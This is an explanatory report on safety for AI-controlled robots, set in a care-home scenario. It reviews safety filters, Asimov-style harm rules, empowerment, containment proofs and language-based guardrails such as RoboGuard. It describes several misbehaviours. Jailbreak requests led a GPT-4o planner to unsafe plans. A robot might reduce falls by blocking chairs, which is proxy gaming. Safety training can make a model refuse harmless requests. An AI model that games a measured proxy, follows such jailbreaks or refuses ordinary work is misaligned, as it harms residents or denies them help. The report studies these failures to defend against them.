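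The moving objects in these simulations travelled at 5 centimetres a second, about a thirtieth of walking speed, so the results provide little evidence about people who walk up to a robot. Wilkinson and colleagues tested a situation closer to that one, using a real arm, two laser scanners and two stereo cameras. A person and a ball kept entering the workspace while the arm twice moved a banana to a bowl, and the computed margin stayed positive throughout. This was one continuous trial, so it shows that the filter can work but not how often it would fail.

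Slow computation was the main barrier to such a trial. Wilkinson and colleagues compute the safety margin, h, by solving Poisson's equation, which also describes the temperature in an evenly heated room whose walls are kept at zero degrees. h is zero on the surface of every obstacle and positive in the free space between them. On a grid with 1-centimetre cells, each update of the whole workspace took 262 milliseconds, long enough for a person to walk 42 centimetres. Using a coarse grid for the whole workspace and a fine one around the task cut this to 8.5 milliseconds.

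In Agarwal's experiment with a real robot arm, a bottle or a box was in the arm's way. The arm touched the obstacle in 3 of 16 runs with the filter and 11 of 16 without it, and completed the task in 11 runs with the filter and 13 without it. Every arm in these four experiments stood on a fixed base, where stopping is nearly always an option, so a walking humanoid would be a much harder test.

The drop to 5% in Huang and colleagues' experiment happened because the filter's changes to the commands add up. Each change is as small as possible, but after a second or two the arm may be somewhere it never was in training, and the model then produces poor commands. The arm had to put a sponge in a basket or close a drawer with an obstacle directly in its path. It hit the obstacle every time without the filter and never with it, but with the filter it rarely finished the task.

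Huang and colleagues then varied the training examples without adding more. People showed the robot curved routes and routes further to the left or right, not just the direct route, with no obstacle on the table. With the filter on, π0.5 now put the sponge in the basket in 65% of runs and closed the drawer in 75%. Examples of people steering around an obstacle raised these figures to 75% and 90%. A different model, GR00T N1.5, also did better with varied examples, though the filter had lowered its success rates less with the original examples.

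The filter was still needed after the varied training. Without the filter, the arm trained on curved routes avoided the obstacle in 80% of the sponge runs, and in only 50% when the obstacle was of an unfamiliar kind or in an unfamiliar place. With the filter, neither model hit anything in 240 runs with familiar obstacles. That is a good laboratory result, but 240 runs are too few to show the reliability engineers expect of protective functions on machines. A filter that failed once in every 80 runs, far more often than engineers expect of such functions, would still have about a 5% chance of producing the same result.

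## Why is it hard to define harm precisely enough for a machine?

A safety filter needs a distance, a speed or a force, and many harms cannot be expressed as any of these. In *The First Law of Robotics*, Weld and Etzioni (1994) looked for a more general way to define them. They turned part of Asimov's law against injuring people into rules for a planner, a program that searches for a sequence of actions to reach a goal.

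### Two kinds of rule

The planner describes the world as a list of facts, such as "the cupboard is closed", and each action as a list of the facts it changes. A dont-disturb rule protects a fact at every step. A restore rule lets the robot change a fact along the way, provided it changes it back by the end. If W₀ is the world at the start and W₁ to Wₙ are the worlds after each of the plan's n steps, the rules for a fact C are:

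- dont-disturb(C): if C is true in W₀, it is true in every state from W₁ to Wₙ.
- restore(C): if C is true in W₀, it is true in Wₙ, unless the order itself requires C to be false.

Suppose the care-home robot has the rules dont-disturb(unbroken(x)) and restore(closed(x)), where x stands for any object, and a resident asks for a glass. The glasses are in a closed cupboard, behind a vase and next to a plate that is already broken. The planner tests each action against both rules:

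1. Opening the cupboard makes "closed" false. The restore rule allows this for now, and the planner adds a last step that closes the door.
2. Pulling out a glass would knock over the vase if the vase were still in front of it. The planner adds an earlier step that moves the vase aside. If it finds no safe way to get a glass, the robot refuses the order.
3. The plate was broken from the start, so the robot does not have to mend it.

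Weld and Etzioni ranked dont-disturb rules above orders, and orders above restore rules. A robot ordered to deliver a glass may therefore leave a cupboard open if it has no other way to deliver the glass, but it may not break a vase.

The method works only if the robot knows every relevant fact at the start, its actions have exactly predictable effects, and nothing changes except through its actions. None of these assumptions holds in a care home, and Weld and Etzioni listed weakening them as the most important open problem.

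A robot's camera may not show whether a vase is standing firmly. If the rule forbids anything that might break an object, the robot can hardly open a cupboard. If the rule allows a one-in-a-thousand chance of breakage, somebody has to choose that number, and a risk that is acceptable for breaking a vase is far too high for breaking a resident's hip.

The rules also don't measure how serious a harm is. A chipped mug and a broken hip each make one protected fact false. A planner that weighed harms would multiply the probability of each by its severity. If someone rated a broken hip a thousand times as bad as a chipped mug, the planner would treat a one-in-a-million chance of breaking a hip the same as a one-in-a-thousand chance of chipping a mug. Few people would accept that ratio, but the planner needs some ratio to compare the two harms. Weld and Etzioni preferred yes-or-no rules partly because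 a planner that looks for the best plan may have to examine every possible plan.

### Harm through inaction

Dont-disturb rules cannot contradict one another, because a robot can obey them all by standing still. But standing still does not satisfy Asimov's law, which also forbids a robot from letting someone come to harm.

Weld and Etzioni considered extending their rules to other people's actions, so that the robot would try to stop a man called Sam from breaking the vase. They pointed out that the robot does not know what Sam is trying to do or when he has finished, so it might tidy away his tools while he is still working. They expected people to find such a robot extremely annoying. They also thought it might turn down useful work to keep looking for dangers to prevent. In a home with 30 residents, for example, somebody may be about to trip at any moment, so a robot with a strict duty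 to prevent falls would patrol all day instead of bringing residents water.

Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an ethical robot*, built a small wheeled robot with a narrow version of this duty and called it A, after Asimov. A second robot, H, stood in for a person and drove towards a hole it could not detect. The hole, a square 60 centimetres wide, existed only in software, and a tracking system supplied the robots' positions. Every half second, a simulator on a laptop tried out about 30 possible moves for A and predicted what would happen to both robots over the next ten seconds.

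The method gives each predicted outcome a danger score, from 0 for safe to 10 for fatal. A low-speed collision might score 4. In a simplified example with four moves, the scores are:

| A's move | Danger to A | Danger to the person |
|---|---|---|
| Turn left | 0 | 10 |
| Go straight on | 10 | 10 |
| Turn right, into the person's path | 4 | 4 |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 |

If the person is equally safe whatever A does, A chooses the move safest for itself. Otherwise, it chooses the move safest for the person. Here A turns right, even though this causes a bump, because every other move ends with the person in the hole.

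The experiment had three parts. On its own, A avoided the hole every time. When H was heading for the hole, A cut it off in every run, and H's own collision avoidance turned it away. Then the team added another stand-in, H2, at the same distance from the hole as H. The results of 33 runs were:

- A rescued both robots in 3 runs.
- A rescued one robot in 16 runs.
- A rescued neither in 14 runs.

A therefore saved nobody in 42% of the runs, although there was clearly time to save one robot. Winfield (2014), in a blog post also called *Towards an Ethical Robot*, explains that A sometimes dithered. It set off towards one robot, detected that the other was also in danger, changed course and ran out of time to save either. Many of the rescues were luck, because no two runs started in exactly the same way and A sometimes happened to detect one danger first and act on it.

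The team could have programmed a rule for choosing between H and H2 but didn't, because they thought ethicists should make it. That is a good reason not to program a preference for one kind of person, but a weaker reason to accept the 14 failures. Saving neither robot is the right choice under hardly any ethical theory, and A could probably have saved one in most of those runs by picking at random and sticking with its choice.

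The experiment also avoided the problem of defining harm. The programmers told A where the hole was, and A assumed that H would keep driving in a straight line. In a care home, nobody marks out the places where a resident might fall. H turned away before A hit it. A resident may not move aside when a robot drives at them, and a collision could break a frail person's hip.

### Rules that conflict

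A robot that has duties to act as well as prohibitions may not be able to obey all its rules at once. Suppose the care-home robot must never grip a resident's arm but must also prevent burns, and a resident reaches for a hot pan. If the designers have ranked preventing burns higher, the robot grips the arm. But a fixed ranking doesn't reflect how serious each harm would be, so the robot would also bruise an arm to keep a fingertip from turning slightly red.

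*Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics* (Salge and Polani, 2017) describes an extreme case in which a robot can prevent the destruction of every robot on Earth only by scratching one person. Under a strict reading of Asimov's ranking, it must let them all be destroyed, even though many people who depended on those robots would then suffer much worse harm than a scratch.

Ranking rules causes another problem when the highest rule can be met to different degrees. Salge and Polani point out that a robot could then spend all its effort on that rule, because it can nearly always do slightly better. If the care-home robot must first minimize the risk of injury, it can always wait another second or move another centimetre away, so it never delivers lunch. Designers can tell the robot to ignore risks below some level, but they have to choose that level, and the robot has to estimate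 tiny probabilities well enough to apply it.

The alternative is to give each rule a weight and let the robot trade one against another. This avoids both absurd results, but someone must again decide how many broken mugs are as bad as a broken hip, and a large enough benefit can outweigh any prohibition. A fixed limit is still better for the few harms that a sensor can measure directly, such as excessive force, because finishing a task sooner should never justify crushing someone's hand.

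### Side effects nobody listed

Weld and Etzioni describe a construction robot ordered to fill a pothole. It repairs the road but leaves a steamroller, lumps of tar and an oil slick in the middle of a busy highway. A human road worker would not need a rule against leaving them there.

A restore rule could make the robot clear the road, but only if someone had thought to write one. The planner also tests only the effects that its designers have listed for each action, and with 50 actions and 400 facts, they have 20,000 combinations to consider. If nobody has recorded that the steamroller drips oil when parked, the planner will not predict the slick, and even a rule that protects the road surface will not prevent it.

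A rule against changing anything does not work either, because it would stop the robot from filling the pothole. A milder rule would make the robot put back whatever its order did not tell it to change, which deals with the steamroller and the tar. But under that rule, a robot ordered to give a resident her fever tablets would have to bring the fever back, because the order does not include lowering her temperature. Somebody still has to decide which changes matter for each kind of work the robot does.

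### A measurement in place of safety

A robot has no sensor for harm, so designers have it measure something that usually goes with harm. *Beyond Asimov; The Three Laws of Responsible Robotics*, a post from CRASAR, an American centre for rescue robotics, describes a researcher who told the press that a robot met Asimov's First Law because it could avoid people, when it was actually avoiding sources of heat. The robot would presumably also have avoided a radiator, and it might have driven into someone whose thick coat hid their body heat.

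A demonstration cannot reveal this mistake if people are the only warm things in the room. A flawed measurement like this becomes more dangerous when robots are trained to improve the measured result. Suppose a care home trains its robots to reduce the number of falls. A robot can do this by standing in front of residents' chairs so that they cannot get up. Falls decrease, but the residents gradually lose the strength to walk.

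The home could add the minutes each resident walks to the robot's score. That would stop the robot from blocking chairs, but it might then lead tired residents around the day room again and again. Each added measurement rules out only the tricks that somebody has already thought of. This is a reason to train the robot on several measurements and also have staff watch it, since a nurse who saw either trick would object to it, even without having predicted it.

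### Situations that arise after the rules

Even a complete list of dangers goes out of date. Suppose the care-home robot collects stray phones every evening and puts them in a charging rack in the hall. Its rules forbid it to move anything on a list of medical devices, which includes oxygen equipment, call buttons and drip pumps. A few years later, a resident gets a blood sugar sensor that sounds an alarm on her phone if her level drops during the night. Phones aren't on the list, so the robot takes hers to the hall, where nobody hears the alarm.

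This is a case of open-texture risk because a phone became a medical device only after the rule was written, whereas an oxygen machine clearly is one. The robot recognised the phone correctly and obeyed every rule, so more accurate cameras would not have helped.

A broader rule, that the robot must leave personal belongings within their owner's reach, would have kept the phone by the bed even if nobody had thought about blood-sugar sensors. Broad rules stay useful longer than lists, but they stop the robot from doing some harmless and useful things, such as charging everyone else's phones. The home can partly fix this by letting staff grant exceptions and withdraw them when a resident's needs change.

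### Can a program check for harm in advance?

*Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) argues that even if somebody solved all these problems and defined harm exactly, no program could reliably identify the programs that would cause it. The proof uses the halting problem, the task of working out from a program and its input whether the program will ever finish. In 1936 the British mathematician Alan Turing proved that no single program can do this correctly in every case.

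The proof runs as follows:

1. Assume that a perfect checker exists. For any program and any input, it works out in a finite time whether running the program will harm people.
2. Take any program T with any input I. T runs in isolation, so it cannot harm anyone by itself.
3. Write a new program that first runs T on I and then, if T finishes, carries out a fixed harmful action.
4. The new program harms someone if T finishes, and harms nobody if T runs for ever.
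5. Give the new program to the checker. Its answer reveals whether T finishes.
6. The checker would therefore solve the halting problem for every T and I. Turing proved that this is impossible, so no perfect checker exists.

For example, T could search for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and someone could program a robot to swing its arm at a bystander as soon as T found one. To know whether this robot was dangerous, the checker would have to settle a question that goes back to Christian Goldbach in 1742 and that mathematicians failed to answer for well over 250 years.

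The proof has little to do with harm. If the robot rang a bell instead of swinging its arm, the same steps would show that no perfect checker for bell-ringing exists. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at the University of Cambridge, traces the core of the argument to a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. The theorem covers every property that some programs have and others lack.

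Alfonseca and colleagues apply the result to a superintelligent machine by assuming that it can run any program. If so, no procedure is guaranteed to stop it exactly when it would do harm. At best, they write, a checker's error rate could be very small but never zero.

A checker can still be right about particular programs. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) had already noted that the proof applies only to arbitrary programs. CSER gives the example of a program that prints one harmless sentence and stops, which is obviously safe. Similarly, Pythagoras's theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement. CSER adds that developers could build even a very capable AI that does not run arbitrary programs.

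Alfonseca and colleagues accept that engineers can prove things about restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains. They doubt this would help with a superintelligence, because people would want to use it on problems like epidemics and poverty, which the researchers think are too broad for such restrictions. They may be right, but a robot that carries trays does not need to run every possible program, so engineers could restrict what it runs.

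Their illustration of how hard prediction can be has since shown how much people can prove about particular programs. Some simple imaginary computers, with only five internal states, run for a very long time before they stop. The longest known run was 47,176,870 steps, but nobody had been able to prove that about 40 other machines of this size never stop. In 2024 an online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, settled the remaining cases and confirmed the record.

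Robot designers also have an easier task than building the perfect checker. They can block every program that a checker cannot prove safe, which rules out some safe programs but lets no dangerous one through. They can also set a time limit. Although nobody may know whether T ever finishes, running it for ten seconds shows whether it finishes within that time. A runtime monitor's task is limited in a similar way, because it simulates only the robot's next step and a complete stop.

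The neural networks in many robots perform a fixed number of calculations for each command, so they always finish. They are hard to verify because they are large and the possible camera images vary enormously. A monitor that looks a few seconds ahead also cannot predict that a phone in the hall will matter at three in the morning. These difficulties are serious, but the halting problem does not cause them.

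### Replacing harm with empowerment

Salge and Polani propose that a robot should protect a person's empowerment, so that it doesn't need a definition of harm. Empowerment measures how much a person's actions can affect what they will perceive a short time later, and a robot can calculate it without understanding the word "injure". Injury usually reduces a person's empowerment, and so does being trapped, blocked or pushed around.

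The definition comes from information theory. Let A be the series of actions a person chooses over the next few steps, and S what they perceive afterwards. Their empowerment is

E = max I(A; S)

I(A; S) is the information, in bits, that the outcome carries about the actions. The maximum is over all the ways in which the person could choose their actions. If each series of actions has one certain outcome, the formula becomes

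E = log₂(number of different outcomes)

Picture a resident on a floor of square tiles. At each step she can move one tile forwards, backwards, left or right, or stay where she is, and she perceives only which tile she is on. The robot looks two steps ahead:

| Situation | Tiles she can be on after two steps | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Open floor, robot out of the way | 13 | 3.70 bits |
| Open floor, robot on the next tile to her right | 11 | 3.46 bits |
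| Wall on her right with a closed door beside her | 9 | 3.17 bits |
| The same wall with the door open | 11 | 3.46 bits |
| She has fallen and cannot move | 1 | 0 bits |

A robot on the tile next to a woman removes two of her possible outcomes, because she can reach neither that tile nor the one behind it. A robot that maximised her empowerment would step aside, open the door, and try to keep her from falling, without needing a separate rule for each action. It would not block her chair to prevent falls, because she could then reach only one tile.

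Empowerment depends on how much control she has as well as how many outcomes are possible. If the robot carried her to a random tile, she might end up anywhere, but her own actions would have no influence on where, so her empowerment would be zero.

Salge and Polani simulated a similar case, in which a laser beam blocks a person's path but cannot damage the robot. The person's empowerment is highest when the robot stands in the beam so that they can pass. When the robot is far away, small changes in its position don't affect the person's empowerment, so the robot cannot use the measure to choose a direction.

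The result depends heavily on how far ahead the robot looks. If it looks only two steps ahead, a box of matches seems to give a resident with dementia more options, because any fire would come later. Salge and Polani compare this with environmental laws, which restrict what people may do now to prevent long-term damage. The computation needed grows quickly as the robot looks further ahead. With five possible actions at each step, there are 25 possible sequences of two actions and 9,765,625 of ten. Researchers have found ways to approximate the answer, but Salge and Polani had demonstrated their proposal for protecting people only in simple simulations.

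The robot also needs a model of what each person can do and perceive. If it assumes that a woman in a wheelchair can climb stairs, it may park at the foot of the ramp because the stairs are still free. What the model counts as perception matters just as much. If it includes only her position, a painful burn that does not stop her from walking does not reduce her empowerment. Adding pain to the model would not solve this, because empowerment measures whether her actions can change what she feels, not whether she feels comfort or pain. Empowerment also gives every tile equal weight, whether it holds her bed or a puddle.

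Helping one person may harm another. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) tested a simulated assistant that maximised one user's empowerment while a bystander shared the grid. The assistant reduced the bystander's empowerment in 106 of 110 layouts. When it instead maximised the two people's combined empowerment, the bystander's empowerment rose in 52% of those 106 layouts and did not change significantly in the rest. In one layout, avoiding harm to the bystander significantly reduced what the user could do. Maximising combined empowerment helps, but it doesn't settle how much of one person's freedom the robot may give up for another's.

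Salge and Polani also propose that the robot maintain its own empowerment, as a substitute for Asimov's rule of self-protection. In one of their simulations, the robot switched off whenever it came too close to a person. Its own empowerment dropped to zero there, which gave it a reason to stay away from people. To balance this, they add a third quantity, which measures how much a person's actions affect what the robot perceives. This was higher around the shutdown distance, where the person could stop the robot by stepping towards it. But the three quantities can conflict, as rules can, so designers have to weight them.

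Salge and Polani treat empowerment as secondary to the robot's main task and do not claim that it is a complete account of ethical behaviour. The case for using it is most convincing when the robot has several acceptable ways to do that task. If two routes to the kitchen both respect the limits on speed, force and distance, the care-home robot could take the one that leaves residents more room to move. A mistake in the model would then mean a short detour for someone.

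## How well do safety rules written in ordinary language work?

Suppose a resident buttering toast at breakfast asks a care-home robot for a table knife, and at three in the morning a confused resident who has just been shouting at his neighbour asks for the same knife. The two handovers can have identical distances, speeds and forces, so a limit on any of these would allow both or forbid both. Measuring empowerment would not help either, because the knife gives each resident more options. But a foundation model can judge that the first handover is ordinary and the second is dangerous, because it has learned from a great deal of text about kitchens, quarrels and dementia.

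This ability has reopened the question of whether robots can follow rules in ordinary language. Many of Asimov's critics had said they could not. The question matters more now because general-purpose models are starting to control robots directly. Anthropic found that a chat model with no training in robotics could, on a good run, write its own tools and walk a four-legged robot slowly through a maze, or move a plate from a counter to a stove. None of the models could control a humanoid without a separately trained program for the movements. Scores on the company's robot tasks ranged from 0.115 for Opus 4 to 0.389 for the newer Mythos Preview. People already instruct these models in words, so it is natural to write the safety rules in words too.

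### Robot constitutions

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, used a robot constitution in AutoRT, a system it presented in January 2024 for collecting training data with many robots at once. AutoRT works like this:

1. A vision-language model describes what is in front of the robot's camera.
2. A language model suggests tasks that suit the scene, such as wiping the counter.
3. The language model compares the suggestions with the constitution, which is part of its instructions, and rejects those that break a rule.
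4. The robot attempts one of the remaining tasks, either by itself or with a person driving it remotely.

The first rule in the constitution for Google DeepMind's AutoRT system came from Asimov and forbade injuring a human being. Other rules barred tasks that involved people, animals, sharp objects or electrical appliances. Over seven months, AutoRT ran up to 20 robots at a time in office buildings and collected about 77,000 attempts at tasks. These attempts cannot show how well the constitution worked by itself, because the robots also stopped if the force on their joints passed a threshold, and a person with an off-switch kept every working robot in sight.

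The AutoRT rules were also broad. A care-home robot that obeyed them could not hand a resident a glass of water, because the task involves a person. In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) tried to produce more precise rules by generating them from real-world data, then using an automatic process to add nuance. For example, "never hand anyone a knife" might become "never hand anyone a knife unless they are preparing or eating food, seem calm and can take it by the handle".

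The team built the ASIMOV benchmark to compare constitutions. It contains about 500,000 situations and 3 million instructions. The situations are based on real scenes and hospital injury reports, and the team used text and image generators to produce many of them. A model judges what a robot should or should not do, and its score is the share of its judgements that agree with people's. The highest score was 84.3%, from a model with a generated constitution. Models with no constitution, or with one written by people, scored lower.

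A score of 84.3% still means that about one judgement in six differed from people's. Some of these errors would make a robot refuse harmless work and others would let it do something dangerous, but the score combines both. The benchmark also contains far more difficult cases than ordinary work such as carrying trays, so the score doesn't measure how often a robot would make mistakes in that work. The generated rules may also have had an advantage over the human ones if they came from data that resembled the test.

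Sermanet and colleagues also compared constitutions of different lengths. A short one, such as "harm nobody", applies to every situation but leaves the model to decide what it requires. A long one settles more cases in advance, but specific rules go out of date, as one did when a resident began using her phone as her blood sugar alarm. A foundation model might have left the phone by her bed if someone had told it what the phone was for. Without that information, it would have had no more reason to do so than a robot following the original rule.

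### RoboGuard

A planner can read a constitution and still propose something that breaks it. Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, therefore built RoboGuard, which sits between the planner and the robot, as Arkin's governor did. The governor's rules came from people. RoboGuard starts with general rules from people, and a language model turns them into exact constraints for each scene:

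1. Before the robot starts work, its designer writes the general rules and describes the actions the robot can take. In the experiments there were three rules: respect privacy, do not physically harm anyone, and avoid potentially hazardous areas.
2. While it works, the robot builds a map of places and objects, including which places connect.
3. A language model that never receives the user's order goes through the rules one at a time, applies each to the map, and writes the result in linear temporal logic. This is a notation for statements about what must always, never or eventually happen.
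4. An ordinary program, with no neural network in it, checks the planner's list of actions against these constraints.
5. If the plan satisfies all of them, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, RoboGuard replaces it with something that does.

Suppose the map of the care home shows a resident undressing in room 12 and broken glass in the east corridor. The language model might produce

always not goto(room 12) and always not goto(east corridor)

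A robot's plan to go from the kitchen through the east corridor to the day room fails at the corridor. The algorithm that Ravichandran and colleagues give either returns the whole plan or replaces it with the safety constraints alone, which the robot could satisfy by staying in the kitchen. The planner itself would have to come up with a route through the west corridor.

Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the robot's final plan satisfies the constraints whatever the planner proposes, but their proof does not cover whether the constraints are the right ones. If the language model does not connect the broken glass with the rule about hazardous areas, the program will approve the route. All of RoboGuard's failures in the tests came from this step. In some scenes, for instance, the model had to recognise that a hammer can be a weapon as well as a tool.

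People have deliberately bypassed the safeguards of robots run by language models, including commercial robots. Ravichandran and colleagues therefore tested RoboGuard with both plain requests for harmful behaviour and requests designed to defeat the planner's own refusals. The requests covered seven kinds of harm, including blocking an emergency exit and knocking a shelf onto a bystander, with ten wordings of each. The team tried all 70 wordings in three types of simulated surroundings, for 210 trials per type of request. The planner ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024.

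| Request | Unsafe plans without RoboGuard | Unsafe plans with RoboGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request for harm | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| Request designed to defeat the planner's refusals | 92.3% | 2.3% |

In the hardest test, the rate with RoboGuard rose to 5.2%. The robot completed all ten safe tasks with and without RoboGuard, but these tasks were easy to approve because they only required finding objects and inspecting harmless areas. A harder test would include safe requests that sound dangerous, such as bringing a hammer to the caretaker.

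In an office building, the designed requests led to unsafe plans 4.3% of the time when the language model reasoned step by step and 12.8% of the time when it did not. The rate without reasoning rose to 25.7% when the team also made the model's output more random. A formal checker that relies on an error-prone interpreter therefore gives much less protection than the proof might suggest.

Ravichandran and colleagues then put RoboGuard on a real wheeled robot. It blocked all 35 harmful requests, including the designed attacks that had worked every time without it, and allowed all ten safe tasks. The 35 requests were five wordings of each of seven harms, so the trials were not fully independent. Even if they had been, a system with a true failure rate of 8% would block all 35 about one time in 20.

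In one of these trials, RoboGuard changed the constraints as the robot moved. The robot was ordered to find a person and collide with them. Its map contained no people at first, so RoboGuard let it explore. Once the robot had found somebody, RoboGuard added a constraint against driving to that person. This works if the robot detects people from far enough away, but RoboGuard does not protect anyone who is missing from the map.

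### Turning meaning into distances

A list of allowed places does not specify how far a robot should keep a hot pan from a child. Ravichandran and colleagues acknowledge that temporal logic may be unsuitable when the details of a robot's motion are critical to safety. Another method uses a language model to identify the dangers in a scene, then turns them into physical limits that a control barrier function can enforce.

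Brunke and colleagues described a safety filter for robots in 2025. The robot builds a three-dimensional map with labelled objects. A language model then looks for unsafe combinations, such as a cup of water above a laptop, which the filter converts into a region above the laptop that the cup may not enter. The model also looks for unsafe movements, such as tilting the cup, which the filter converts into a limit on the cup's angle. They demonstrated the filter on a real robot arm in a kitchen, with either a person or a learned controller steering the arm. Ravichandran and colleagues object that the constraints cannot change while the robot is working.

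Kim and colleagues give an example in which safety rules should change with the situation. A robot is carrying a hot pan to the counter when a child walks towards its path. A fixed rule against hot objects near children would block the plan, and the robot would freeze with the pan in its hand. They propose instead that the robot's minimum distance from the child increase from 0.3 metres, which is enough to avoid a collision, to 1.0 metre because the pan is hot. The robot then slows down and puts the pan somewhere further away, and it gives up only if it cannot keep the larger distance.

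Increasing the minimum distance while the robot is near someone can suddenly put it in breach of the limit. Suppose the child is 0.8 metres away when the model identifies the pan as hot and the limit rises from 0.3 to 1.0 metres. The safety margin falls from 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 metres to 0.8 − 1.0 = −0.2 metres. A barrier function with α = 1 per second would then make the robot back away from a standing child at 0.2 metres per second or more, perhaps into somebody behind it. A designer could avoid this by applying the larger distance as soon as the robot picks up anything hot, before there is a child in the room.

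There is less evidence for filters based on meaning than for RoboGuard. The hot pan example only illustrates how such a filter is meant to work. The large simulated tests of AEGIS measured collisions, so they provide little evidence about whether its vision-language model would recognise that a pan is hot.

### What the newest models change

Google DeepMind's second benchmark, ASIMOV-2.0, is closer to a robot's work than the first. Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, divided it into three parts:

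- **Injury:** the model estimates how likely and how severe an injury is.
- **Constraints:** the model receives the limits of a particular robot and points to the objects in a picture that the robot may handle.
- **Video:** the model watches an accident develop and gives the last moment at which someone could have prevented the injury.

*ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing robots at the sites where they work, summarises the results. The models understood danger better in text than in video, none reasoned adequately about the limits of a specific robot body, and models small enough to run on a robot scored lower than large ones in data centres.

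Newer models have improved on these results. On 30 July 2026, Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics ER 2, a model that plans a robot's tasks and leaves the movements to a separate vision-language-action model. Hansen and Xu (2026) report in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* that it followed physical constraints and detected people nearby better than its predecessor, ER 1.6, and other frontier models. It also stopped a humanoid when someone came close and let the robot resume only when the area was clear. IT Brief UK reported that the company called ER 2 its safest robotics model so far on the second ASIMOV benchmark.

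The same release introduced ASIMOV-Agentic, which tests decisions during a task as well as judgements about a scene. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) says the test measures whether the planning model refuses unsafe tool calls, predicts whether a task is possible, and asks a person for help when uncertain. This is a better test for a care-home robot than another set of pictures, because the robot should often ask a nurse. *ARC* points out that such a test still does not determine what a particular robot is allowed to do at a particular site.

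In its model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), Google DeepMind tells users not to use the new model for safety-critical work, such as in healthcare, or wherever a malfunction could foreseeably cause death, injury or property damage. This would probably rule out using it in an 80 kg humanoid that works among frail residents, even if the robot only carried laundry.

RoboGuard's figures of 1.3% and 92.3% are also dated, because they describe a planner built on GPT-4o, and newer planners may refuse more or less often. *LEASH* (2026) makes the same kind of comparison with current models, testing each planner with and without a safeguard also called LEASH. The simulated tests cover 92 tasks in 3,312 runs, with planners that include GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon. The tests on a real robot arm add Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7, but each combination of planner and safeguard gets only one attempt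 at each of 13 tasks. A planner that caused danger in one run out of five would still have about a 5% chance of completing all 13 without an incident.

In preliminary trials for *LEASH*, GPT-6 Luna moved the real arm so unpredictably that the team left it out of the physical tests to protect the operators and the robot. Good performance in conversation, or even in simulation, is therefore a poor reason to connect a new model to a robot arm.

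### One trained model or separate layers?

Developers can also train safety into the planner. They show it examples of good and bad behaviour, or have it criticise its own answers against written principles, and adjust the network until it tends to give safe answers. This training can influence every decision, including those nobody wrote a rule for. It doesn't require a second model to check each plan, and if the planner rarely proposes anything dangerous, other safeguards have less to catch.

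Jindal and colleagues trained models to reason about the limits of a specific robot before answering. The project page, *ASIMOV Benchmarkv2*, claims that these models have the best results so far in tests of constraint satisfaction and that their written reasoning makes their decisions easier for people to follow. This is direct evidence for the trained-in approach, because ordinary models of 2025 were bad at following a robot's physical limits.

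Kim and colleagues argue that training alone cannot be enough, because nothing stops a wrong decision from reaching the motors. They add that real-world data contain very few catastrophic accidents, so models get the least training on the worst cases. Ramnauth and colleagues similarly describe the assurance from training as statistical, meaning that training makes bad behaviour less likely but does not rule it out. Training also often makes models refuse harmless requests. For example, a robot might refuse to bring a resident the scissors for her knitting.

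Kim and colleagues instead propose two gates outside the planner. A decision gate checks the plan and can reject it or ask the user what they meant. An action gate checks every command to the motors and changes those that would break a physical limit. The decision gate would stop the robot from giving a knife to the confused resident, and the action gate would keep it from bumping into him. The two gates have to coordinate, because if each applies its strictest rule independently, the robot may be unable to do anything.

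RoboGuard's results give each side some support. When people asked plainly for something harmful, GPT-4o's training prevented nearly all unsafe plans, so RoboGuard could only reduce a rate that was already 1.3%. When requests were designed to defeat that training, the training failed more than nine times out of ten, and RoboGuard's separate layer stopped nearly all the unsafe plans. A robot in a building open to visitors should be ready for both kinds of request, so these figures favour adding the layer.

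These results do not show that a separate safety layer works better than training for robots. The planner, GPT-4o, was a general model, and Ravichandran and colleagues did not compare RoboGuard with a planner trained specifically for robot safety. RoboGuard also used GPT-4o to judge safety. The guard did better than the planner because it never received the user's request and because a simple program enforced its conclusions. The experiment is good evidence for separating the model that judges safety from the user giving orders, but weaker evidence that safety has to come from outside the planner.

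The broader claim that separate layers are necessary comes from a position paper that argues from examples. It is convincing for the action gate, since a force limit works whatever mistake the planner makes. It is less convincing for the decision gate, which usually needs a foundation model of its own. Ramnauth and colleagues describe the underlying trade-off, which is that a safeguard can cover many situations weakly or a few strongly. A trained judge covers the knife, the scissors and the hot pan, but nobody can prove that it will judge them correctly.

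Developers can use both approaches. Google DeepMind trains its models for safety and, according to Parada, also uses traditional physical safety measures. For the care home, a planner with good safety training, a separate judge for unusual requests and fixed limits on force and speed would work better together than any one of them alone. If the budget covered only one safeguard outside the planner, it should be the fixed limits, because a wrong judgement does less damage when the robot moves slowly and with little force.

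### Between a judgement and a movement

A model that gives the right answer about a scene can still fail to act safely in it. It may correctly identify hot soup as a burn risk but fail to detect that the lid is loose. It may also lack facts about the people in the building. For example, a robot could harm a thirsty resident by bringing them water, because some people who have difficulty swallowing need thickened drinks, and ordinary water could get into their lungs. *From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of safety research on robots and other AI systems with bodies, concludes that robots doing specialised work need knowledge of the particular field as well as general common sense. The care home would have to give the robot each resident's dietary restrictions and keep them up to date.

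Safety checks that use language models can also be too slow. A cup that slides off a table 90 centimetres high hits the floor in about 0.43 seconds, and a model that reasons in sentences is unlikely to finish by then. One RoboGuard check uses about 4,300 tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes, which is few enough to check a plan during a task. The *LEASH* team left Grok 4.7 out of its simulations partly because the model was slow. Kim and colleagues suggest that the action gate restrict the robot's movements while the decision gate is still working. The care-home robot could slow down whenever an unfamiliar object appears in its path and speed up once the judge has identified it.

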